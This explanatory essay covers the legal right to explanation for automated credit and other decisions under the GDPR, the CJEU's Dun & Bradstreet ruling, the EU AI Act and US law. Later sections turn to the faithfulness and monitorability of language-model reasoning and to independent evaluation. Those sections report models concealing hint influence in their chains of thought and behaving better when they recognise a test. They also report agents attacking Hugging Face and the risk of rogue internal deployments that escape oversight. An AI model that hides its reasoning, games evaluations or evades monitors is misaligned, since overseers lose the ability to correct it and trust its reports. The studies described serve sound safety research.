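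National judges had already begun to check whether human involvement in automated decisions was real. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts by automated decision, because human involvement was little more than symbolic. It has become harder to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by putting an employee or another company at the end of the process. But neither the article nor the right to explanation that the CJEU later derived from the GDPR covers decisions by a lender whose staff really do reconsider each case.

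### The €10 phone contract

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The agency later sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". This information did little to explain the refusal.

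CK won an order for meaningful information about the logic involved, and an Austrian court confirmed it in 2019. But the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the order, thought the agency had already disclosed enough. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) describes how a Vienna court then appointed an expert to determine what the agency would have to disclose. This included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that CK could check the answer.

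The judges started instead from the purpose of the information. Article 22 lets people express their view and contest an automated decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. Selbst and Powles had made much the same argument in 2017. The judges concluded that Article 15, the right of access, gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result. They used Recital 71 to interpret the binding articles, so it mattered little that the recital itself is not binding.

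A company must therefore explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The CJEU added several details:

- Handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. Neither is concise and intelligible.
- The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and the complexity of the system is no excuse for leaving her without an explanation.
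- A national court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.
- If Dun & Bradstreet's actual assessment differed from the one it sent CK, it must explain the difference.

The reference to different data describes a counterfactual explanation, which the judges offered as one acceptable possibility and did not require.

The CJEU also limited the use of trade secrets. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU ruled out such a blanket exclusion. SCHUFA could therefore no longer withhold the factors and weights from OQ merely by saying they were secret.

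According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the national court has to resolve CK's dispute itself, and the ruling's interpretation binds other national courts that face a similar question. The ruling did not award CK a particular document, and national courts still have to decide how much detail is enough.

### What this asks of a deep network's operator

The word "actually" comes close to making faithfulness a legal requirement. A plausible account of why people like the applicant default would not suffice, even if she found it helpful. The network's weights would not suffice either, because they are faithful but unintelligible. The operator needs an explanation that is both faithful and intelligible, but the judges did not say how to test whether it matches the model.

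Suppose a credit agency's network gives a customer a score of 42, and the phone company requires 50. The agency changes one item at a time and reruns the network:

| Change to her data | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | Refused |
| One late payment fewer | 47 | Refused |
| Two late payments fewer | 55 | Approved |
| Male instead of female | 51 | Approved |

Each row is a true statement about what this network does, so the rows are easier to defend than a feature attribution, whose numbers depend on a choice of comparison group. But the judgment does not specify which variations a company must disclose, and the agency would much rather report the effect of the late payments than the effect of CK's sex. This matters in CK's case because the Vienna expert listed date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data that might have gone into her score.

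A careful operator would tell the customer what kinds of data it used, her score, the pass mark, and which changes to her data made the most difference, whether or not she could make them herself. It would also check that these changes still worked at nearby values. The operator can do all this without following the network's computation, but it must keep the exact version of the network that made the decision, along with her data at the time, because a retrained network might produce a different result.

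The customer usually can't check any of it, because she can't run the network. The Vienna court worried that a right to information would be useless if a company could give false information. A data protection authority is in a better position, because the GDPR empowers it to obtain all the information it needs for its work. It could demand access to the model and rerun the four cases in the table, which would tell it much more than looking at the weights.

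### The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The GDPR covers personal data and, in Article 22, decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, instead sorts systems by their use. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including credit scoring, recruitment, school admissions, public benefits and parts of policing. Systems for these uses are generally high-risk, with exceptions for minor tasks such as organizing files. AI used as a product such as a medical device, or as a safety component in a product such as a lift, is also high-risk if EU law already requires an outside body to assess that product.

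The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. A bank that buys a credit-scoring network is a deployer, and one that builds its own is both. Most technical duties fall on the provider, which must manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and design the system to record events automatically.

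Under Article 13, providers owe a duty of transparency mainly to deployers. A system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain the output. Article 13 does not exclude opaque networks. For example, a bank could correctly interpret a score of 42 if the provider told it that 12% of past applicants with that score had defaulted, and for which groups the figure was less reliable, even if neither company could explain how the network produced the score.

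Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limitations, interpret or disregard its output, and stop it where appropriate. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Explanations alone may not achieve this, as Bansal and colleagues' experiments showed. A bank would do better to have its loan officers record their own assessment before they see the score, a step that helped in the Microsoft apartment experiments. It could also insert some cases with known errors and count how many the officers catch.

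Under Article 15, a high-risk system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must declare its accuracy in the instructions. The Act sets no numerical targets like those in the IDx-DR trial, such as the share of defaults a credit model must predict. A provider can plausibly meet all these duties with a deep network, using testing for much of the evidence.

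### When the provider may assess itself

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment. For credit scoring, recruitment and nearly all other uses in Annex III, the Act as adopted in 2024 lets the provider do this alone. The provider checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and verifies that its design process and monitoring match the documentation. It then signs a declaration, applies the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

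Biometric systems face stricter rules. Providers may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications issued by the Commission. Otherwise, an outside body must carry out the assessment. Products such as medical devices keep their existing procedures, which usually involve an outside body for devices with significant risks. The EU will therefore require independent assessment for some network-based diagnostic systems but not for networks that decide who can borrow.

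Self-assessment differs from certification because no authorised body decides whether the system complies. Regulators can inspect the documentation later and impose fines, so the provider has a reason to be careful. But a bank that buys a credit network with a CE mark is relying on the seller's own conclusion that it complies.

A substantially modified system needs a new assessment. If the network keeps learning in service, changes that the provider planned and documented in the initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This resembles the American change control plans for medical devices, except that no regulator approves the plan for a credit model in advance.

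Harmonised standards are supposed to turn phrases such as "appropriate accuracy" into something engineers can test. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC fell well behind schedule. Their draft on quality management, prEN 18286, was the first to reach public enquiry, in October 2025, but a draft at that stage creates no presumption of compliance. It also covers how a company organises its work, so it cannot establish how accurate a credit model must be.

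The shortage of standards was one reason for delaying the Act's high-risk rules. SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* (2026) reports that the Commission wanted to postpone them by up to 16 months and start them once it had confirmed that the necessary standards and tools were available. The final amendment set fixed dates instead, moving the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Digital Policy Alert records that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for Annex III. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* lists conformity assessment and the duties for high-risk systems as other subjects of the May compromise.

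### The AI Act's own right to explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to explanation even when a human makes the final decision. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, unless the system is for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person may then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

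Article 86 covers many of the decisions that Article 22 leaves out. If a loan officer considers the network's score together with payslips and an interview, the decision is not solely automated, so the applicant cannot rely on the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling. Under Article 86, she could still learn that the score counted against her, that the officer also thought her job was insecure, and which consideration mattered more.

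It is less clear that the bank would have to explain the score. To explain "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure", the bank might only have to say that it treats scores below 50 as a strong reason to refuse. An applicant could reasonably reply that the main elements of a decision include whatever produced the low score. The article applies only so far as other EU law does not already provide the right, so the GDPR will probably remain the main route to an explanation of fully automated decisions.

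The postponement also left the starting date of Article 86 uncertain. The Commission drafted the delay to cover Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the duties of providers and deployers. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on that drafting the right to an explanation has applied since its original date, 2 August 2026. A bank could object that the right concerns high-risk systems, and that the rule for classifying systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. The wording slightly favours the applicant, because Article 86 identifies the systems by reference to Annex III, but an applicant who wants reasons now would be unwise to rely on the article alone.

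### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. It has not become law and is separate from the amendment that delayed the AI Act.

The Commission wanted to replace the opening of Article 22, which gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions. The new text would allow companies to make such decisions, but only under the existing exceptions. This would change the emphasis more than the result, because the CJEU already treats the article as a prohibition with exceptions. A change to the contract exception would matter more in practice. It would let a lender rely on that exception even if a human could have made the same decision, which would resolve in the lender's favour the doubt Brkan described about the word "necessary".

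Under the proposal, companies could automate more decisions but would still have to explain them. The proposal replaced only the first two paragraphs of Article 22. It kept the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision, and left unchanged the wording in Article 15 that the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling relies on.

Member states resisted the proposal to weaken Article 22. In March 2026 the digital rights network EDRi analysed a leaked Council draft and, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to the article's "architecture". A second EDRi article, *The Digital Omnibus*, described the proposal as no longer present.

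That was true of the article's structure, but by May part of the Commission's idea had returned, if it had ever fully gone. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text dated 21 May, restores the right not to be subject to an automated decision. But under Recital 38, a company may automate a decision even if a human could also make it. Where several automated methods are equally effective, the company should choose the less intrusive one. This recital matters more to a lender than whether the article begins with a right or a permission.

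The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Summaries of it focus on AI training, cookies and the definition of personal data. Neither White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* nor KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) mentions a change to Article 22. This suggests that the article was no longer a major point of dispute, but it is not evidence that the Council dropped the language on contracts. The May draft remains the clearest indication of what the governments intended.

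Another part of the package could affect explanations more directly, because the right in *Dun & Bradstreet* depends on an access request under Article 15. KIberblick reports that the October position would make it easier for companies to refuse unfounded or excessive requests. The Commission had wanted to let companies refuse requests made for purposes other than data protection, an argument a lender might have tried against an applicant preparing a discrimination claim. The Council of the EU's May draft requires the company to demonstrate abusive intent, for example by showing that the person offered to withdraw the request in return for a benefit. This better protects an applicant who only wants the reasons for a decision, but the draft also counts an intention to "adversely affect a judicial procedure" as abuse, which a company facing a lawsuit might try to interpret broadly.

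The European Parliament has not adopted its position. In June, its civil liberties and industry committees produced a joint draft report. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), it largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position and that Parliament is expected to settle its own in February 2027. Parliament and the Council must then negotiate, and until they agree, Article 22 stands as the CJEU interpreted it.

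### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American lenders have a narrower duty, but it applies much more predictably. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to give specific reasons for a refusal whether a person, a scorecard or a deep network made the decision, and regardless of how strongly they relied on a score. They normally have 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant, and must either include the reasons or tell the applicant how to request them.

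The reasons a US lender gives must accurately describe the factors it considered, so faithfulness matters as much as it does in the EU. But the reasons can be less detailed, as the store-card case of Sara Higgins showed. "Too many late payments" might be enough in Missouri, while a customer in Vienna could expect to learn how the agency used those payments.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied this duty to complex algorithms in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that a lender may not use a model if the model's complexity prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. Some lenders use post-hoc explanations, but the bureau noted that these are approximations and that lenders must be able to validate their accuracy, which may not be possible for less interpretable models. In 2023 it added that a lender may not just tick the nearest box on the bureau's sample form if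 that box does not reflect the real reason. If a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where she shops, for example, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

The circulars are guidance, which the bureau can withdraw without asking Congress, as it did with dozens of documents in May 2025. A lender gains little from a withdrawal, because the duty to give accurate reasons comes from the Act and its implementing regulation. Without the circulars, however, lenders would lack the clearest official statement of how that duty applies to a deep network.

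California has written a broader rule on automated decisions into its consumer privacy regulations. From 1 January 2027, businesses covered by the state's privacy law must comply if they use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing or healthcare. They must notify people beforehand and, on request, explain the system's logic and how it led to the outcome. The rule is closer to the GDPR than to federal credit law. It will have limited effect for borrowers because the state's privacy law exempts personal information covered by federal financial privacy law, which includes most of what is in a loan application.

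Colorado's 2024 AI act, as passed, required a business that made an adverse decision with a high-risk system to state the principal reasons, how far the system had contributed, and the type and source of the data. The person affected could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The act combined American credit law's requirement to give specific reasons with Article 86's requirement to explain the system's role. Lawmakers later postponed its start from February to June 2026.

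The table sets out the main duties in the EU, federal credit law and California.

| Rule | Who receives the information | What it must cover | When | Could a post-hoc explanation satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | People subject to fully automated significant decisions | That such decisions occur, their logic and likely consequences | When the company collects the data, or soon after it gets them elsewhere | Usually unnecessary; a clear general description may do |
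| GDPR, Article 15, after *Dun & Bradstreet* | A person who asks about such a decision | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and the result | Normally within a month of the request | Yes, if it is intelligible and matches the network; tested counterfactuals are the safest choice |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The deployer of a high-risk system | Purpose, accuracy, limitations and how to interpret the output | With the system, from December 2027 or August 2028 | It can help, but measured performance matters more |
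| AI Act, Article 86 | A person harmed by a decision based on most Annex III systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | On request; the start date is open to argument | In part; the deployer must also describe what its staff did |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A refused credit applicant | The specific principal reasons | Within 30 days of a completed application, or later on request | Yes, if the lender can validate that the reasons are accurate |
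| California privacy regulations | A person subject to a significant automated decision | The system's logic and how it led to the outcome | Notice before use and details on request, from January 2027 | Probably, though most credit data are exempt |

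## Explaining and certifying large language models, 2023–2026

A credit-scoring network outputs a number, and its operator has to find the reasons separately. A lender that used a large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, could ask it why it had refused an applicant and get a fluent answer. That answer does not necessarily describe how the model reached its decision, though it may look like the intelligible explanation the EU's Court of Justice asked for.

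A large language model is a deep network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The model therefore produces an explanation in the same way as any other text. MYCIN answered WHY from a record of the rules it had applied, but a language model has no such record. Its training rewards text that resembles human writing or that graders prefer, whether or not an explanation matches the computation that produced the answer.

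Since 2024, developers have also sold reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Each token in the chain becomes part of the input for later tokens, so the chain can contribute to the answer, much as written working helps with long division. But the network also does a lot of computation at each step that does not appear in the text.

### Planting a reason to see if the model mentions it

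Nobody knows the true reasons for a model's answer, so researchers test its chain of thought by introducing a reason themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the answer changes to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought acknowledges it. If the hint changes 30 out of 100 answers and the model acknowledges it in 12 of those 30, its faithfulness rate is 40%.

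Anthropic's researchers ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the model's answer, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so length did not indicate faithfulness. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models used hints more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

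Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. When the hint was an answer suggested by the user, the models acknowledged it only 53.9% of the time.

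The gap between the best and worst models is probably real, but smaller differences may not be. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, because it is often unclear whether mentioning a hint in passing counts as admitting its influence.

For someone who wants reasons, the difference between a response's chain of thought and its final answer matters more. Keywords acknowledging the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. The reason may simply be that final answers are short and leave out most things. Either way, a person who sees only the answer usually doesn't learn about the hint.

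The problem also occurs on ordinary questions, without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for inconsistencies, such as a model giving the same answer to two questions that require opposite answers and justifying each with a different argument. Reasoning models did better than others but were still not entirely faithful. As with the tests that scrambled the weights behind heat maps, a good score is weaker evidence than a bad one, because a model that mentions every planted hint may still omit influences that nobody tested.

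### Whether a model's own words could meet a legal duty

Text written by a language model could form part of a lawful explanation, but the text alone is not evidence that the explanation is accurate. *Dun & Bradstreet* and American credit law both require the reasons given to match the actual decision. An employer that automatically rejects job applicants must meet the same requirement under the GDPR.

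Suppose a lender's language model refuses an applicant and writes that her income is too low. The lender can rerun the model on altered applications, as it would with a credit network. Because the software usually picks tokens partly at random, it should run each version several times:

| Application | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| As submitted | 18 |
| With €15,000 more income | 17 |
| With a different postcode | 4 |

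The postcode affects the decision, while her income, the stated reason, makes almost no difference. A letter giving her income as the reason would therefore be false, however reasonable it sounded. If income had affected the decision and the postcode had made almost no difference, the lender could send the letter and keep the test as evidence.

The letter is also several steps removed from the model's computation. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish the network's internal activity, the raw chain of thought, the summary that a developer may release in its place, and the explanation shown to users. Each step can remove hesitations and corrections or make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. Their experiments cover only the internal activity and the raw chain, so how much is lost in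 the later steps is still unknown. A lender that rents a commercial model may never see the raw chain.

A safer design uses the language model for only part of the task. Young describes a method called Faithful CoT, in which a model translates a question into a program and ordinary software runs the program to get the answer. A lender could similarly use a language model to extract income and missed payments from an applicant's documents, and leave the decision to a scorecard. The reasons for the decision would then come from the scorecard, and the applicant could check the extracted figures against her own papers. The method does not work for judgements that nobody can express as a program, such as whether a cover letter is persuasive.

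### Reading the chain of thought for warnings

An incomplete chain of thought can still help a monitor detect problems. If an AI agent writes that it will switch off a log and then does so, a monitor can stop it, even if the text leaves out other things. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

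Faithfulness and monitorability need separate evidence. Li and colleagues asked a panel of three language models to judge another model's analyses of possible security flaws in code. The panel saw the code, the reasoning, the conclusion and a reference answer. It labelled the main model's analyses as "correct", "partially correct" or "incorrect", and chose the right label 42% of the time. Labelling everything "correct" would have scored 53%. Across three models' analyses, the panel recognised only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones. In one case it accepted an argument that null characters in a string would overflow a buffer, which a human expert rejected because all the functions involved stop at the same null character. Newer monitors might do better, but not because they can see more of the reasoning, since this panel saw all of it and still could not judge it.

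Researchers can also bypass the text by using a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin on predicting whether a model would use a hint. Probes applied before the model had written anything predicted this as well as a language model that read the whole chain of thought.

Chains of thought have become less informative in some of the newest models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". The model can also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, although its reasoning remained legible. Developers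 can make the problem worse by penalising suspicious statements in the chain of thought during training, because the model may learn to omit the statements but keep the behaviour.

Davies and Bearman propose that developers report five things for each model: whether outsiders can see the raw chain of thought and relevant details of the architecture, how readable the chain is, how faithful it is, how much harmful behaviour escapes the monitor, and how much reading the chain improves on watching actions alone. By October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each reported some of these, but none had reported all five. Together they had covered all five, so reporting the full set is feasible. But they used their own private tests, so the results are hard to compare or reproduce.

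### One finding from inside a network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the computations inside a network that produce its behaviour. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, investigated why Claude 3.5 Haiku gave wrong answers to people who said they intended harm. They wrote 129 questions, each with two possible answers, and the model answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement of harmful intent to each question, the model answered 62 correctly (48.1%), about what guessing would give.

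The explanation involves attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from one place in the text to another. A head calculates a list of numbers called a query for the current position and another called a key for each earlier position. Multiplying the query and a key number by number and adding up the products gives a score s for that position (leaving out a scaling constant). The share of the head's attention that position i receives is

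e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ).

If the correct answer scores 2 and the wrong one 0, the correct answer gets 88% of the attention. If its score drops to −1, its share falls to 27%, and the head copies information mostly from the wrong answer.

Goel and colleagues found a mechanism that lowers the score in this way. They described the network's activity in terms of features, which are patterns across many units that researchers can often match to a concept. Harm-detection features in the keys combined with a refusal feature in the query to reduce attention to the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, or 120 correct answers, and recovered a net 58 of the 67 answers the model had lost.

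This is better evidence than a heat map, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the behaviour changed as predicted. But suppressing a refusal feature might make the model more cooperative in some other way, so the recovery does not prove the whole account. Nine questions still went wrong. The study covers one narrow behaviour in a model that is now old, and Anthropic's team asks readers to treat such updates like preliminary results from a lab meeting. Explaining every decision of a large model in this much detail would be an enormous task.

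### The retreat from complete explanation

Two of the leading teams no longer make reverse-engineering networks their priority. Google DeepMind's researchers announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar shift at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

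Monitors that inspect a model's internal activity are more urgently needed because written reasoning is becoming less reliable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Investigators also need to know what drove a model's decisions when it does something it should not, such as breaking into a real computer system. Tools that translate internal activity into text have proved easier to develop than a full account of the mechanism. Anthropic already uses some in production monitors, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

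These tools are improving quickly. The Jacobian lens estimates which concepts a model represents in its middle layers. It does this by calculating how small changes in those layers would affect the model's output, averaged over many positions in many texts, but some positions add mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sorted the model's activity into clusters, calculated an estimate for each, and largely discarded those that gave poor results. The new version revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

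Other researchers still try to explain models through their individual components. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that individual neurons are easier to describe than researchers had assumed. If they are right, the field may have given up on neurons too early. But a catalogue of neurons would not by itself explain why a model refused a particular loan.

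### Why product certification fits these models badly

Certifying a runway camera starts from a fixed task, but customers use the same general-purpose model to write letters, summarise medical notes and operate other software. The developer does not know all the uses in advance, and an error rate that is harmless in one use may be unacceptable in another.

A large language model's operational design domain is practically unlimited. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 100 tokens. Most are gibberish, but nobody can list the meaningful ones or say how often each will occur. Test results therefore cannot give a reliable failure rate for the model as a whole. Users also invent new uses after release, and some search for prompts that cause failures.

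Testing also assumes that a system behaves the same way under test as in service. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, lists evaluation awareness among the weaknesses of tests carried out just before release. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in service, a problem that does not arise with a runway camera. Apollo also points out that serious harm can occur while a company is still using a model internally. In 2026, for instance, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and according to Apollo the problem arose much earlier in development than the stage covered by final testing.

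Frequent updates make large language models harder to certify. Anthropic's recent releases, for example, include Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. When an aircraft design changes, EASA requires the developer to repeat the affected parts of the assessment. After retraining a general-purpose model, a developer cannot easily tell which behaviours stayed the same, so it is unclear which parts of an assessment it would have to repeat.

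A narrow product built on a language model is easier to certify than the model itself. A hospital could keep the model at one version, accept only one kind of document, limit the output to a few codes, and test the system on past cases. The certificate would cover the hospital's system but provide very little evidence about how the model behaves in other uses.

### What developers must do and what they promise

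The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems. Since August 2025, providers of new models have had to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. A voluntary code of practice describes ways to comply. The European Commission can request documents and evaluate a model itself, but a provider does not need a conformity assessment or anyone's approval before release.

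Developers also publish safety frameworks that name dangerous capabilities and promise safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal, set in February 2026, to build an internal system that could find ways around the company's safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic compared the two, declared the goal met in October, and removed it from the roadmap. The goal was specific enough to check, but Anthropic chose it, judged the result and decided what came next, so the process was closer to self-assessment than certification.

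In autumn 2026, Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees can use Anthropic's internal tools and that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from their reports.

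OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its plan, which includes checking whether training encourages models to subvert human control and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes a condition that Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

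Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) sets out the terms of a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce takes no payment and can read raw chains of thought. OpenAI decides whether to grant further access, may request redactions, and does not allow public results about models it uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete results.

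OpenAI's pilots give assessors less than the employee-like access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

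### Could this become certification?

The optimistic case starts with how these assessments resemble aviation certification, where authorities examine both the product and how the company develops it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as organisations. It concluded that their internal AI agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them very hard to stop. The companies had no right to approve the report. METR could repeat this kind of assessment periodically, regardless of when the companies release new versions. Common rules are also emerging. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Davies and Bearman suggest that embedded assessors or an independent verification organisation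 repeat their audit with deeper access.

The sceptical case is that the assessors lack the authority that makes certification matter. None of them can stop a release, and no law sets the requirements a model must meet. They also depend on the companies' goodwill. METR let each company leave its pilot without public notice, and admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not important to its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers must largely take those conclusions on trust.

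Legislation could solve many of these problems by giving assessors guaranteed access, independent funding and the power to block a release. Assessors would still lack a test that predicts a model's behaviour in every future use, and the decline in monitorability is weakening one source of evidence. OpenAI had reported that decline but still released GPT-6 Astra, and there was no agreed limit that the model could have failed to meet.

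Certifying companies' procedures is therefore more realistic than certifying general-purpose models. An inspector could check whether monitoring covers all internal use, whether staff investigate its alarms, and whether the company reports incidents on time. Those requirements could stay the same when the model changes, though meeting them would not show that the monitors catch everything that matters.
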